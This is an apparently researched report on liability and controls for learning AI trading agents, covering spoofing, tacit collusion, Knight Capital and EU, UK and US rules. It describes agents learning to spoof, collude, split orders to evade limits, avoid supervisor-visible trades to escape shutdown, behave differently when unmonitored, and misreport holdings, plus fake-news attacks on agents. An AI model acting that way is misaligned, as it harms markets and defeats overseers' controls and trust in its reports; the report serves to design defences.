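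Since January 2026, California has barred defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This helps victims who already have a valid claim, but the federal spoofing ban still requires proof of intent.

The agent's strategy could also fall outside the US definition of spoofing, which requires intent to cancel the order before it fills. Cartea and colleagues found cases in which the agent does better if its large order fills. Even a person who planned such a trade might not intend to cancel, so a US regulator would need a broader rule. The EU and UK test would still apply if the order gave a misleading signal.

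### If the agent learns to collude

Competition law leaves a wider gap in both the US and the EU. Suppose the firm's agent and a rival's agent learn to hold back their orders without communicating. In 1993, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". EU law goes a little further by covering concerted practices, in which firms "knowingly" replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, but neither firm here knows that it is cooperating. The agents' smaller orders also give no obviously false signal, so market-abuse rules probably wouldn't cover them.

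The result could change if two language-model agents exchange messages about prices. A regulator would then have something that resembles an agreement, though it would still have to persuade a court that the software's messages bind the firms.

A shared supplier creates another route to liability. In a 2016 case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a message in which the operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, announced a cap on discounts. The court held that travel agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. By analogy, trading firms would risk liability if they knew that their common supplier had designed its agents to avoid competing with each other. Buying the same agent without knowing this is much weaker evidence of collusion.

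### Is the existing law enough?

Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman argued in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* that manipulation law may fail against learning agents. Shearer's experiments on benchmarks support the factual part of their argument. Wellman worries that developers could escape responsibility by saying they never programmed the manipulation. He told Michigan News Source that people have to work out what intent means for AI.

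A court could look for intent in the agent's calculations. If the value a Q-learning agent assigns to a large bid depends entirely on cancelling the bid after a sale, its behaviour closely resembles a spoofer's plan. But the court would still have to decide why a plan stored in software should make a person guilty.

In an article on securities fraud and wire fraud, four lawyers at Ropes & Gray also identify proof of intent as a key challenge when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern on its own. The firm's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises the article.

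Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl added a concern about opacity in a 2021 article subtitled *Why the 'Black Box' Matters*. If nobody can explain an agent's decisions, a regulator may struggle to prove causation as well as intent. For example, if a price rises just after the agent's bid, the cause could be the bid or news that arrived in the same second.

An agent's opacity is a less serious obstacle than it may seem, because investigators can test software in ways they can't test a person. They can copy the agent, run it thousands of times in a simulated market, and check whether it still posts large bids when it has nothing to sell. This requires the firm to keep the exact version that traded, along with its data, and the tests don't show what the agent's owner knew.

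Yavar Bathaee reached a similar diagnosis in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) and proposed a sliding scale. Courts would keep the usual tests where people supervise a system closely and can understand it. The more autonomous and opaque the system, the more a court would focus on whether its owner was careless in deploying or supervising it.

Hall took the opposing view in 2024, saying of trading algorithms that "the buck stops with the manager". He argued that UK regulators already hold trading managers to conduct requirements, so managers must make sure that their algorithms comply. He also said that if an opaque agent behaves differently from the simplified explanation its manager relied on, the manager is responsible for the difference, because the manager chose a complex model over a simpler one.

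Some of this disagreement comes from differences between UK and US law. Hall was speaking about the UK, where a regulator can act on misleading orders without proving intent and can discipline a manager for lack of care. The concern Barr and his co-authors raise applies most strongly in the US, where poor supervision does not in itself make a manager guilty of spoofing. US regulators can punish poor supervision separately, but the CFTC's general supervision rule applies only to firms and people registered with it, and a firm trading its own money may not be registered.

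*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation can fail to deter manipulation by AI. Even a rule that doesn't require intent will deter little manipulation if regulators rarely detect it.

### Possible changes to the law

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, Yadav (2016) found problems with applying intent and recklessness, negligence, or strict liability standards to automated trading. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. The table compares these standards with a test based on effects.

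| Rule | What it would deter | Whom it might wrongly punish |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-based test | Misleading orders, whether planned or learned | Market makers whose honest cancellations look like spoofing |
| Recklessness in deployment | Ignoring alerts or an obvious danger | Few careful firms, though a court could exaggerate in hindsight how obvious the danger was |
| Negligence in deployment | Skipping tests that a reasonable firm would run | Firms that followed normal practice before experts agreed on better tests |
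| Strict liability | Using an agent whose likely harm outweighs its value | Careful firms, especially small ones that one bad outcome could bankrupt |

An effect-based test needs a reliable way to recognise spoofing. Suppose a surveillance program checks 100,000 sequences of orders, of which 100 are spoofing. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, producing 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. A regulator that fined every flagged firm would mostly punish honest traders, so it would have to examine each firm's positions and profits, and whether the pattern recurred.

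A recklessness rule avoids most of these mistakes but gives firms a reason not to monitor their agents closely. A firm that does may find warning signs that later count against it, while a firm with poor monitoring can say it knew nothing. A negligence rule removes this advantage by treating failure to monitor as a fault.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters less if regulators miss most cases. Suppose a test costs a firm $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance that its agent spoofs from 10% to 2%. Spoofing would cost other traders $5 million, so the test prevents $400,000 of expected harm a year and is worth running. The next table shows the compensation the firm can expect to pay, assuming a court would regard the test as reasonable care.

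| Rule and chance of detection | Without the test | With the test | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict liability, 100% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligence, 100% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Strict liability, 25% | $125,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, 25% | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |

If regulators catch every case, running the test saves the firm money under either rule. If they catch only a quarter of cases, skipping it saves money unless the penalty is more than twice the harm under strict liability, or 1.6 times the harm under negligence. Strict liability also makes the firm pay for the 2% risk that remains after the test, so the firm may decide to give the agent less freedom or not use it at all. Under negligence, other traders bear that risk.

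These calculations support an effect-based rule for firms, with larger penalties for those that skipped sensible tests and prison only for people who intended to manipulate. EU and UK law is already fairly close to this. The rule would be a substantial change for the US, and market makers could reasonably ask for clear guidance on which patterns of cancellation are acceptable. The rule would not address tacit collusion, where the orders themselves may look ordinary.

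### The CFTC forum of 28 October 2026

US regulators have begun to discuss who is responsible for what trading agents do. The CFTC (2026) organised a series of public roundtables on new financial technologies and devoted the first to what it calls "Super Intelligence". One of its two sessions was about agents that carry out transactions for market participants. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026), the agenda covered which CFTC requirements might apply to such agents but contained no regulatory decision. The named speakers came from companies and industry or advocacy groups, including the trading-technology firm Architect and the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds.

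The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up the cryptocurrency to help run a blockchain in return for payment, and spends the rewards on groceries (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. He said the current framework assumes that regulators can identify each participant and the financial role it performs.

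The refrigerator is a harder case than the futures firm because its owner may not know that it trades. Holding the owner liable would deter almost nothing, whereas the manufacturer could test the software and set its limits. For professional firms, registration status could determine whether the CFTC's supervision rule applies.

Selig also saw benefits, since agents could give smaller traders and businesses risk-management tools like those of large institutions. But agents might make unexpected choices as markets change, trade in correlated ways if their models are similar, and act too fast to monitor easily. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and asked the industry for feedback. His remarks don't settle who would be liable in the spoofing example.

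### Enforcement cases in 2025 and 2026

No regulator is publicly known to have brought a case over manipulation that a trading agent discovered by itself. The closest recent cases involve strategies or software that people designed.

India's market regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order against the US trading firm Jane Street in July 2025 and sought to recover about 48 billion rupees (some $570 million) in alleged unlawful gains. SEBI alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed up an index, while building a much larger options position that would gain when the index fell. Later that day it sold the shares and futures. On one day in January 2024, by SEBI's figures, Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on options. The firm denied manipulation, described its trading as index arbitrage and appealed.

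Shearer and Rauterberg's benchmark experiment suggests that an agent rewarded for total profit could learn the same pattern. SEBI relied heavily on the pattern of trades and positions, which investigators could also reconstruct for an agent. It also stressed that Jane Street had continued after the exchange warned it in February 2025. A similar warning to the owner of a learning agent would make it much harder to argue that nobody knew about the trading pattern.

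In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed an antitrust settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would restrict the company's use of competing landlords' confidential data. The case concerned information that rivals shared through a common supplier, so it offers little guidance on agents that learn to hold back from competing just by watching public prices.

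## What controls does a learning trading agent need?

A firm can break US trading rules without intending harm if it sends orders to the market without adequate controls. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, did so on 1 August 2012, when its software bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight's software followed fixed rules, but a learning agent can send orders just as fast and is harder to predict.

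### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg from all eight of the router's servers but missed one, where the flag still activated it.

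Power Peg originally counted completed trades and stopped once it had filled the parent order. Knight later moved the counter, so the function no longer stopped when the order was filled. The table is based on the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

| Date or time | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers | A safeguard against activating old code |
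| 2005 | Knight moves the counter | A retest of Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician fails to copy the new software to one server | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Staff receive 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | An alert that somebody must act on |
| After 9:30 | The eighth server keeps sending child orders for parent orders it has already filled | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
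| Same morning | Unexplained positions pile up in an account with a $2 million limit | A firm-wide limit that blocks new orders automatically |
| During the search for the fault | Staff remove the new software from the seven working servers, which activates Power Peg there too | Clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and was short $3.15 billion in 74 others. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

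If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. But Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. The firm's main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

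### What the rules already require

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm itself. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an erroneous price or size. A broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

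Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers algorithmic trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, sets out the technical details, and the UK has kept its own version. Firms must test algorithms before using them, monitor trading in real time and have a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders at once. Each year they must assess their own compliance and write a validation report.

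Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds. At its average pace, Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so alerts can't replace automatic blocks.

The most detailed recent guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, drew on a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how supervisors should read the rules. Firms normally need five automatic checks on their orders:

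- a range of acceptable prices
- a maximum value per order
- a maximum number of shares per order
- a limit on messages to the exchange
- a limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself without a person stepping in

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. It also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, a check that would have stopped Knight's router.

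Other changes in 2025 and 2026 have been modest. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing parts of its rules on trading across exchanges and making conforming amendments to the market access rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026). Such amendments mostly adjust cross-references, so the duty to set limits would probably survive. The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, but Ren and colleagues note that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

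### Retraining as a change to the software

These rules work best when a firm tests one version of its software and runs that version until it approves another. But a learning agent can change overnight without anyone editing its code. ESMA says firms should consider new tests after changes such as retraining, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change.

Suppose an agent sells shares for a fund and leaves 10% of each sale for the last half hour of the day. The firm requires a new test if an update changes this percentage by more than five points. Nightly retraining raises it by 0.2 points, so no update requires a test, but after 100 trading days the agent leaves 30% for the last half hour. If the firm compared each version with the last one it tested instead of the previous day's, it would require a test on the 26th day.

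The simplest safeguard is to freeze the agent so that it doesn't learn while it trades. Developers can train a copy separately, test it and then replace the old version with it. Freezing also protects the agent from what Hall calls opponent shaping, in which agents influence each other's learning. For example, a rival might offer good prices whenever the agent trades slowly, until the agent learns to do so, and then exploit the habit.

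A frozen agent can't adapt when the market changes, and it keeps any bad strategies it has already learned. The Q-learning traders that learned to punish their rivals had stopped changing their strategies long before the researchers measured the collusion. A firm therefore has to look for unwanted strategies before it freezes the agent.

Agents built on language models are harder to freeze. Ren and colleagues point out that suppliers update the models they host, so the running model may differ from the one the firm tested. An agent may also store beliefs in its memory and act on them days later. Even with the same model and memory, it may make different decisions from one run to the next. The firm needs to keep the model version and prompt fixed, save the agent's memory, and run each important test many times.

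Under ESMA's guidance, a firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It's also worth testing the version the firm would go back to in an emergency, because Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software.

### Tests in a market that reacts

RTS 6 also requires stress tests, in which a firm's systems must cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. These tests show whether the computers can keep up, but they provide little evidence of what an agent will do in a market crash.

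The FCA found a similar weakness in the UK when it reviewed firms that trade with their own money. It published the results on 21 August 2025 (Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). The firms' simulations were often unsophisticated and focused on whether systems worked rather than whether the algorithms might behave improperly (Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*).

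A test on recorded prices can easily miss manipulation, because nobody in it reacts to a false bid. Hall recommends testing in a "sandbox", an isolated simulated market, with several agents that respond to each other.

The earlier experiments support this idea, since the agents learned to spoof or to punish rivals in markets that reacted to their orders. The results also depended heavily on which rivals the agents faced, so a firm should test its agent against several sets of rivals, including copies of the agent itself and agents that keep learning during the test.

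A clean result also needs a large number of trials. If an agent doesn't misbehave in n independent trials, the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still reasonably consistent with the result (at 95% confidence) is about

3 / n

After 1,000 simulated trading days without spoofing, the agent might still spoof on 0.3% of trading days, or about three days every four years. Even this estimate assumes that the simulated market behaves like the real one.

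Adversarial testing looks for failures more directly by searching for the inputs most likely to cause them. Hall argues this is necessary because neural networks may not respond smoothly to changes in their inputs. An agent that trades normally when prices fall by 2% or 4% could still sell everything when they fall by 3.1%. Hall would also use such tests to look for hidden incentives, for example by checking whether an agent sells more in a simulated crash when its own selling makes the crash more profitable.

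Experiments covered by Ren and colleagues show that small changes to a trading agent's inputs can do serious damage. In *Adversarial News*, researchers altered headlines on a single day using hidden text and lookalike letters from other alphabets, which reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case. Another system, AutoRedTrader, wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how the trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 27% changed the trade.

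These results are good evidence that adversarial tests find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that a firm can make an agent safe by fixing them, because an attacker can try something new.

### Orders that pass every limit

In the earlier spoofing example, the agent's false bid was for 4,000 shares at $10, or $40,000. A limit of $1 million per order wouldn't block it. A limit on messages wouldn't either, because the agent needs to send only a few.

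To catch the pattern, a firm needs surveillance software that links an agent's buy and sell orders, including those on different exchanges. To catch benchmark manipulation, the software also needs data on the other contracts the firm holds. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance, but Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that some firms' systems in the FCA's review had not kept up with the scale and complexity of their trading. Agents that collude by trading less also stay within every limit. Finding them requires a test like Tran and Yu's, in which researchers force one agent to deviate.

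A learning agent may also learn to avoid a limit. ESMA says traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. But if an agent is rewarded for completing a sale and its large orders keep being blocked, it may well learn to split them. The limit should therefore apply to the agent's total trading over a period as well as to each order.

Having a person approve every order is rarely practical. If each order takes ten seconds to check, an agent that sends one order a second would keep ten supervisors busy without a break, and they would probably soon stop reading carefully. Their time is better spent approving the whole sale, its limits and any exceptions.

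Human approval doesn't exempt a firm from the EU rules either. ESMA still considers trading algorithmic if software chose the price, timing or size of an order and a person then approved it. Software that only suggests an investment falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm executes the trade.

### After the kill switch

The European Commission's kill function cancels unfilled orders but doesn't affect the shares a firm already owns or has sold short. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

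A kill switch can increase a firm's risk. Suppose an agent buys $50 million of shares and plans to sell index futures of the same value to hedge against a fall in the market. If someone presses the switch between the two trades and the market then falls by 3%, the firm loses about $1.5 million that the futures would have covered.

A firm needs a plan for the positions left open when it stops an agent. If it still trusts the agent to finish its hedge, it could use a less drastic setting that blocks only trades that add to the firm's risk. Otherwise, a trader or a simple fixed-rule algorithm has to take over. Selling everything immediately is a poor default, because a large automatic sale can cause the kind of fall seen in the Flash Crash.

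The switch should also work outside the agent. For a language-model agent, this means cutting off its access to the broker as well as telling it to stop. If the agent is still learning and loses reward whenever someone stops it, it could learn to avoid trades that supervisors notice instead of dangerous trades. Leaving shutdowns out of the training data would reduce this risk.

### Training an agent on the rule book

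Controls outside the agent can block a bad order, but it would be better if the agent didn't try to place one. Hall suggests training trading agents on the regulators' rule book, using a method that Anthropic described in 2022. The developer gives a language model a written "constitution" of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against those principles and revises it, and the developer then trains the model on the revised answers. Anthropic reported that this made its model less harmful and improved the trade-off between being harmless and being helpful.

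In the same way, a trading agent could check its planned orders against a rule such as "do not post a bid that you intend to cancel". This method requires an agent that understands language, so it wouldn't work directly for a network that processes only prices and order sizes. Byrd's spoofing penalty is the closest equivalent for such a network.

Anthropic's results concern a chatbot, so they don't show how well the method would work in trading. The insider-trading experiments offer a rough indication, since general training in honesty nearly halved how often teams of agents traded on an illegal tip, but no firm could accept the remaining rate. Training on the actual rules might work better, although many rules are vague or depend on intent.

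Hall says the training would have to continue. Developers would need to correct any gap between the agent's behaviour and the purpose of a rule, and repeat old lessons so the agent didn't forget them. They would also have to check that the agent values compliance itself, rather than just not getting caught. One way is to plant the same fictitious tip in two sets of runs and mention monitoring in only one. If the agent breaks the rule more often when monitoring isn't mentioned, the training has probably taught it only to avoid getting caught.

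### Records that a reviewer can use

When something goes wrong, the firm has to find out why. Ren and colleagues propose that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the firm's records alone, including what the agent read, which tools it used, what it ordered and whether a person stepped in.

They illustrate this with a fictional trade in Nvidia shares. The agent receives an altered headline about analysts upgrading the company. It stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares on the third day and buys 1,000 more on the fifth. After a loss on the ninth day, the agent's explanation refers to an upgrade. A reviewer needs other records to discover that the headline was never in the original news feed and that the same stored belief led to both purchases. The agent also reports holding 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

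Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of information that a firm should record. The table groups them by the question they help to answer.

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What did the agent know? | Time-stamped inputs; its memory; messages from other agents |
| What was running? | The version of the model, the prompt and the settings |
| Why did it trade? | Its stated reasoning and confidence; the purpose and authorisation of each order |
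| What did people do? | Approvals, overrides and escalations |
| Is the account true? | Exchange or broker records; a rerun with the same inputs; a history of how accurate its forecasts were |

None of the reviewed studies recorded all ten. Researchers most often recorded the agent's stated reasoning, which is the weakest evidence, and least often reran a decision with identical inputs. In the Nvidia example, a reviewer could rerun the second decision many times, with and without the altered headline, to see whether the headline led to the purchase.

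For now, even a firm with complete records may be able to tell that something went wrong without finding out where it started. On a benchmark of tasks that teams of agents had failed, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### What the FCA expects

On 23 November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build or buy an agent. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, which risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

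Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents. A broker, for example, would need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and how the customer can get help. Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation if their agents give financial advice or provide payment services, even if they call themselves technology providers.

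Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA describes two ways for consumers to give an agent authority. They can approve each transaction or let the agent act within limits set in advance. Approving each transaction is more realistic for someone who invests once a month than for a firm whose agent trades every second. But customers who choose limits need to set them well, and few have risk specialists to help them.

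The FCA's expectations are broad, so each firm still has to turn them into specific settings.

### A control sheet for one large sale

Suppose a fund wants an agent to sell 2 million shares in one day. The price is $20, so the holding is worth $40 million. Other traders usually exchange 20 million shares a day, or about 256,000 every five minutes. The fund's control sheet might look like this:

| Control | Setting | What happens at the limit |
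|---|---|---|
| Shares sold plus open offers | 2,000,000 | Hard block |
| Size of one order | 10,000 shares | Hard block |
| Direction | Sales only | Hard block on any purchase |
| Speed over five minutes | 12% of other traders' volume, and never more than 50,000 shares | Hard block until sales fall below the limit |
| Price of one order | 1% below the midpoint price | Hard block |
| Price since the start | $19.20, a fall of 4% | Pause until the portfolio manager decides |
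| Share of the sale made in the last half hour | 15%, compared with 8–12% in tests | Alert to the trader and the risk manager |
| Software | The tested version, frozen for the day | No trading if the version differs |
| Kill switch | The trader or the risk manager can use it alone | Cancel all offers, block new ones and hand over to the trader |

The ban on purchases prevents the false bids in the spoofing example, and it doesn't interfere with the agent's task, which is only to sell. A market maker couldn't use this control because it has to buy as well as sell.

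The speed limit has two parts because of the Flash Crash, when a selling program sped up as trading volume rose. If other traders' volume rose to five times its normal level, the 12% limit alone would let the agent sell about 154,000 shares in five minutes, but the fixed limit keeps it to 50,000.

Suppose a fault stops the agent from learning that its orders have been filled, so it keeps selling. It sends five orders a second, each for 10,000 shares. Every order passes the size check, and in five minutes the agent could sell 15 million shares for $300 million, if there were enough buyers. With the speed limit, it can sell at most 50,000 shares, worth $1 million, while someone investigates. The software that enforces the limits must get its count from the broker or exchange, because the agent's own count is wrong in this case.

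The price floor has a drawback too. With a daily volatility of 2%, an ordinary random fall would reach it on roughly one day in 20. Selling then pauses and the portfolio manager has to decide quickly whether to carry on. Some of these pauses will delay a sale that should have gone ahead.

Every row also needs a named owner, since the FCA's review found that some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for their controls. The portfolio manager could own the total and the price floor, while the risk manager owns the hard blocks and the trader cannot change them.

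If the trader uses the kill switch after the agent has sold 1.2 million shares, the fund still owns 800,000, worth $16 million at the starting price. A further fall of 3% would cost it $480,000. A fixed-rule algorithm that sells at 5% of other traders' normal volume would need more than five hours to finish, so the fund might have to keep some shares overnight. It could sell index futures in the meantime, which would protect it against a fall in the whole market but not against bad news about this one company. The fund should choose between these options before the sale begins and write the choice on the sheet.
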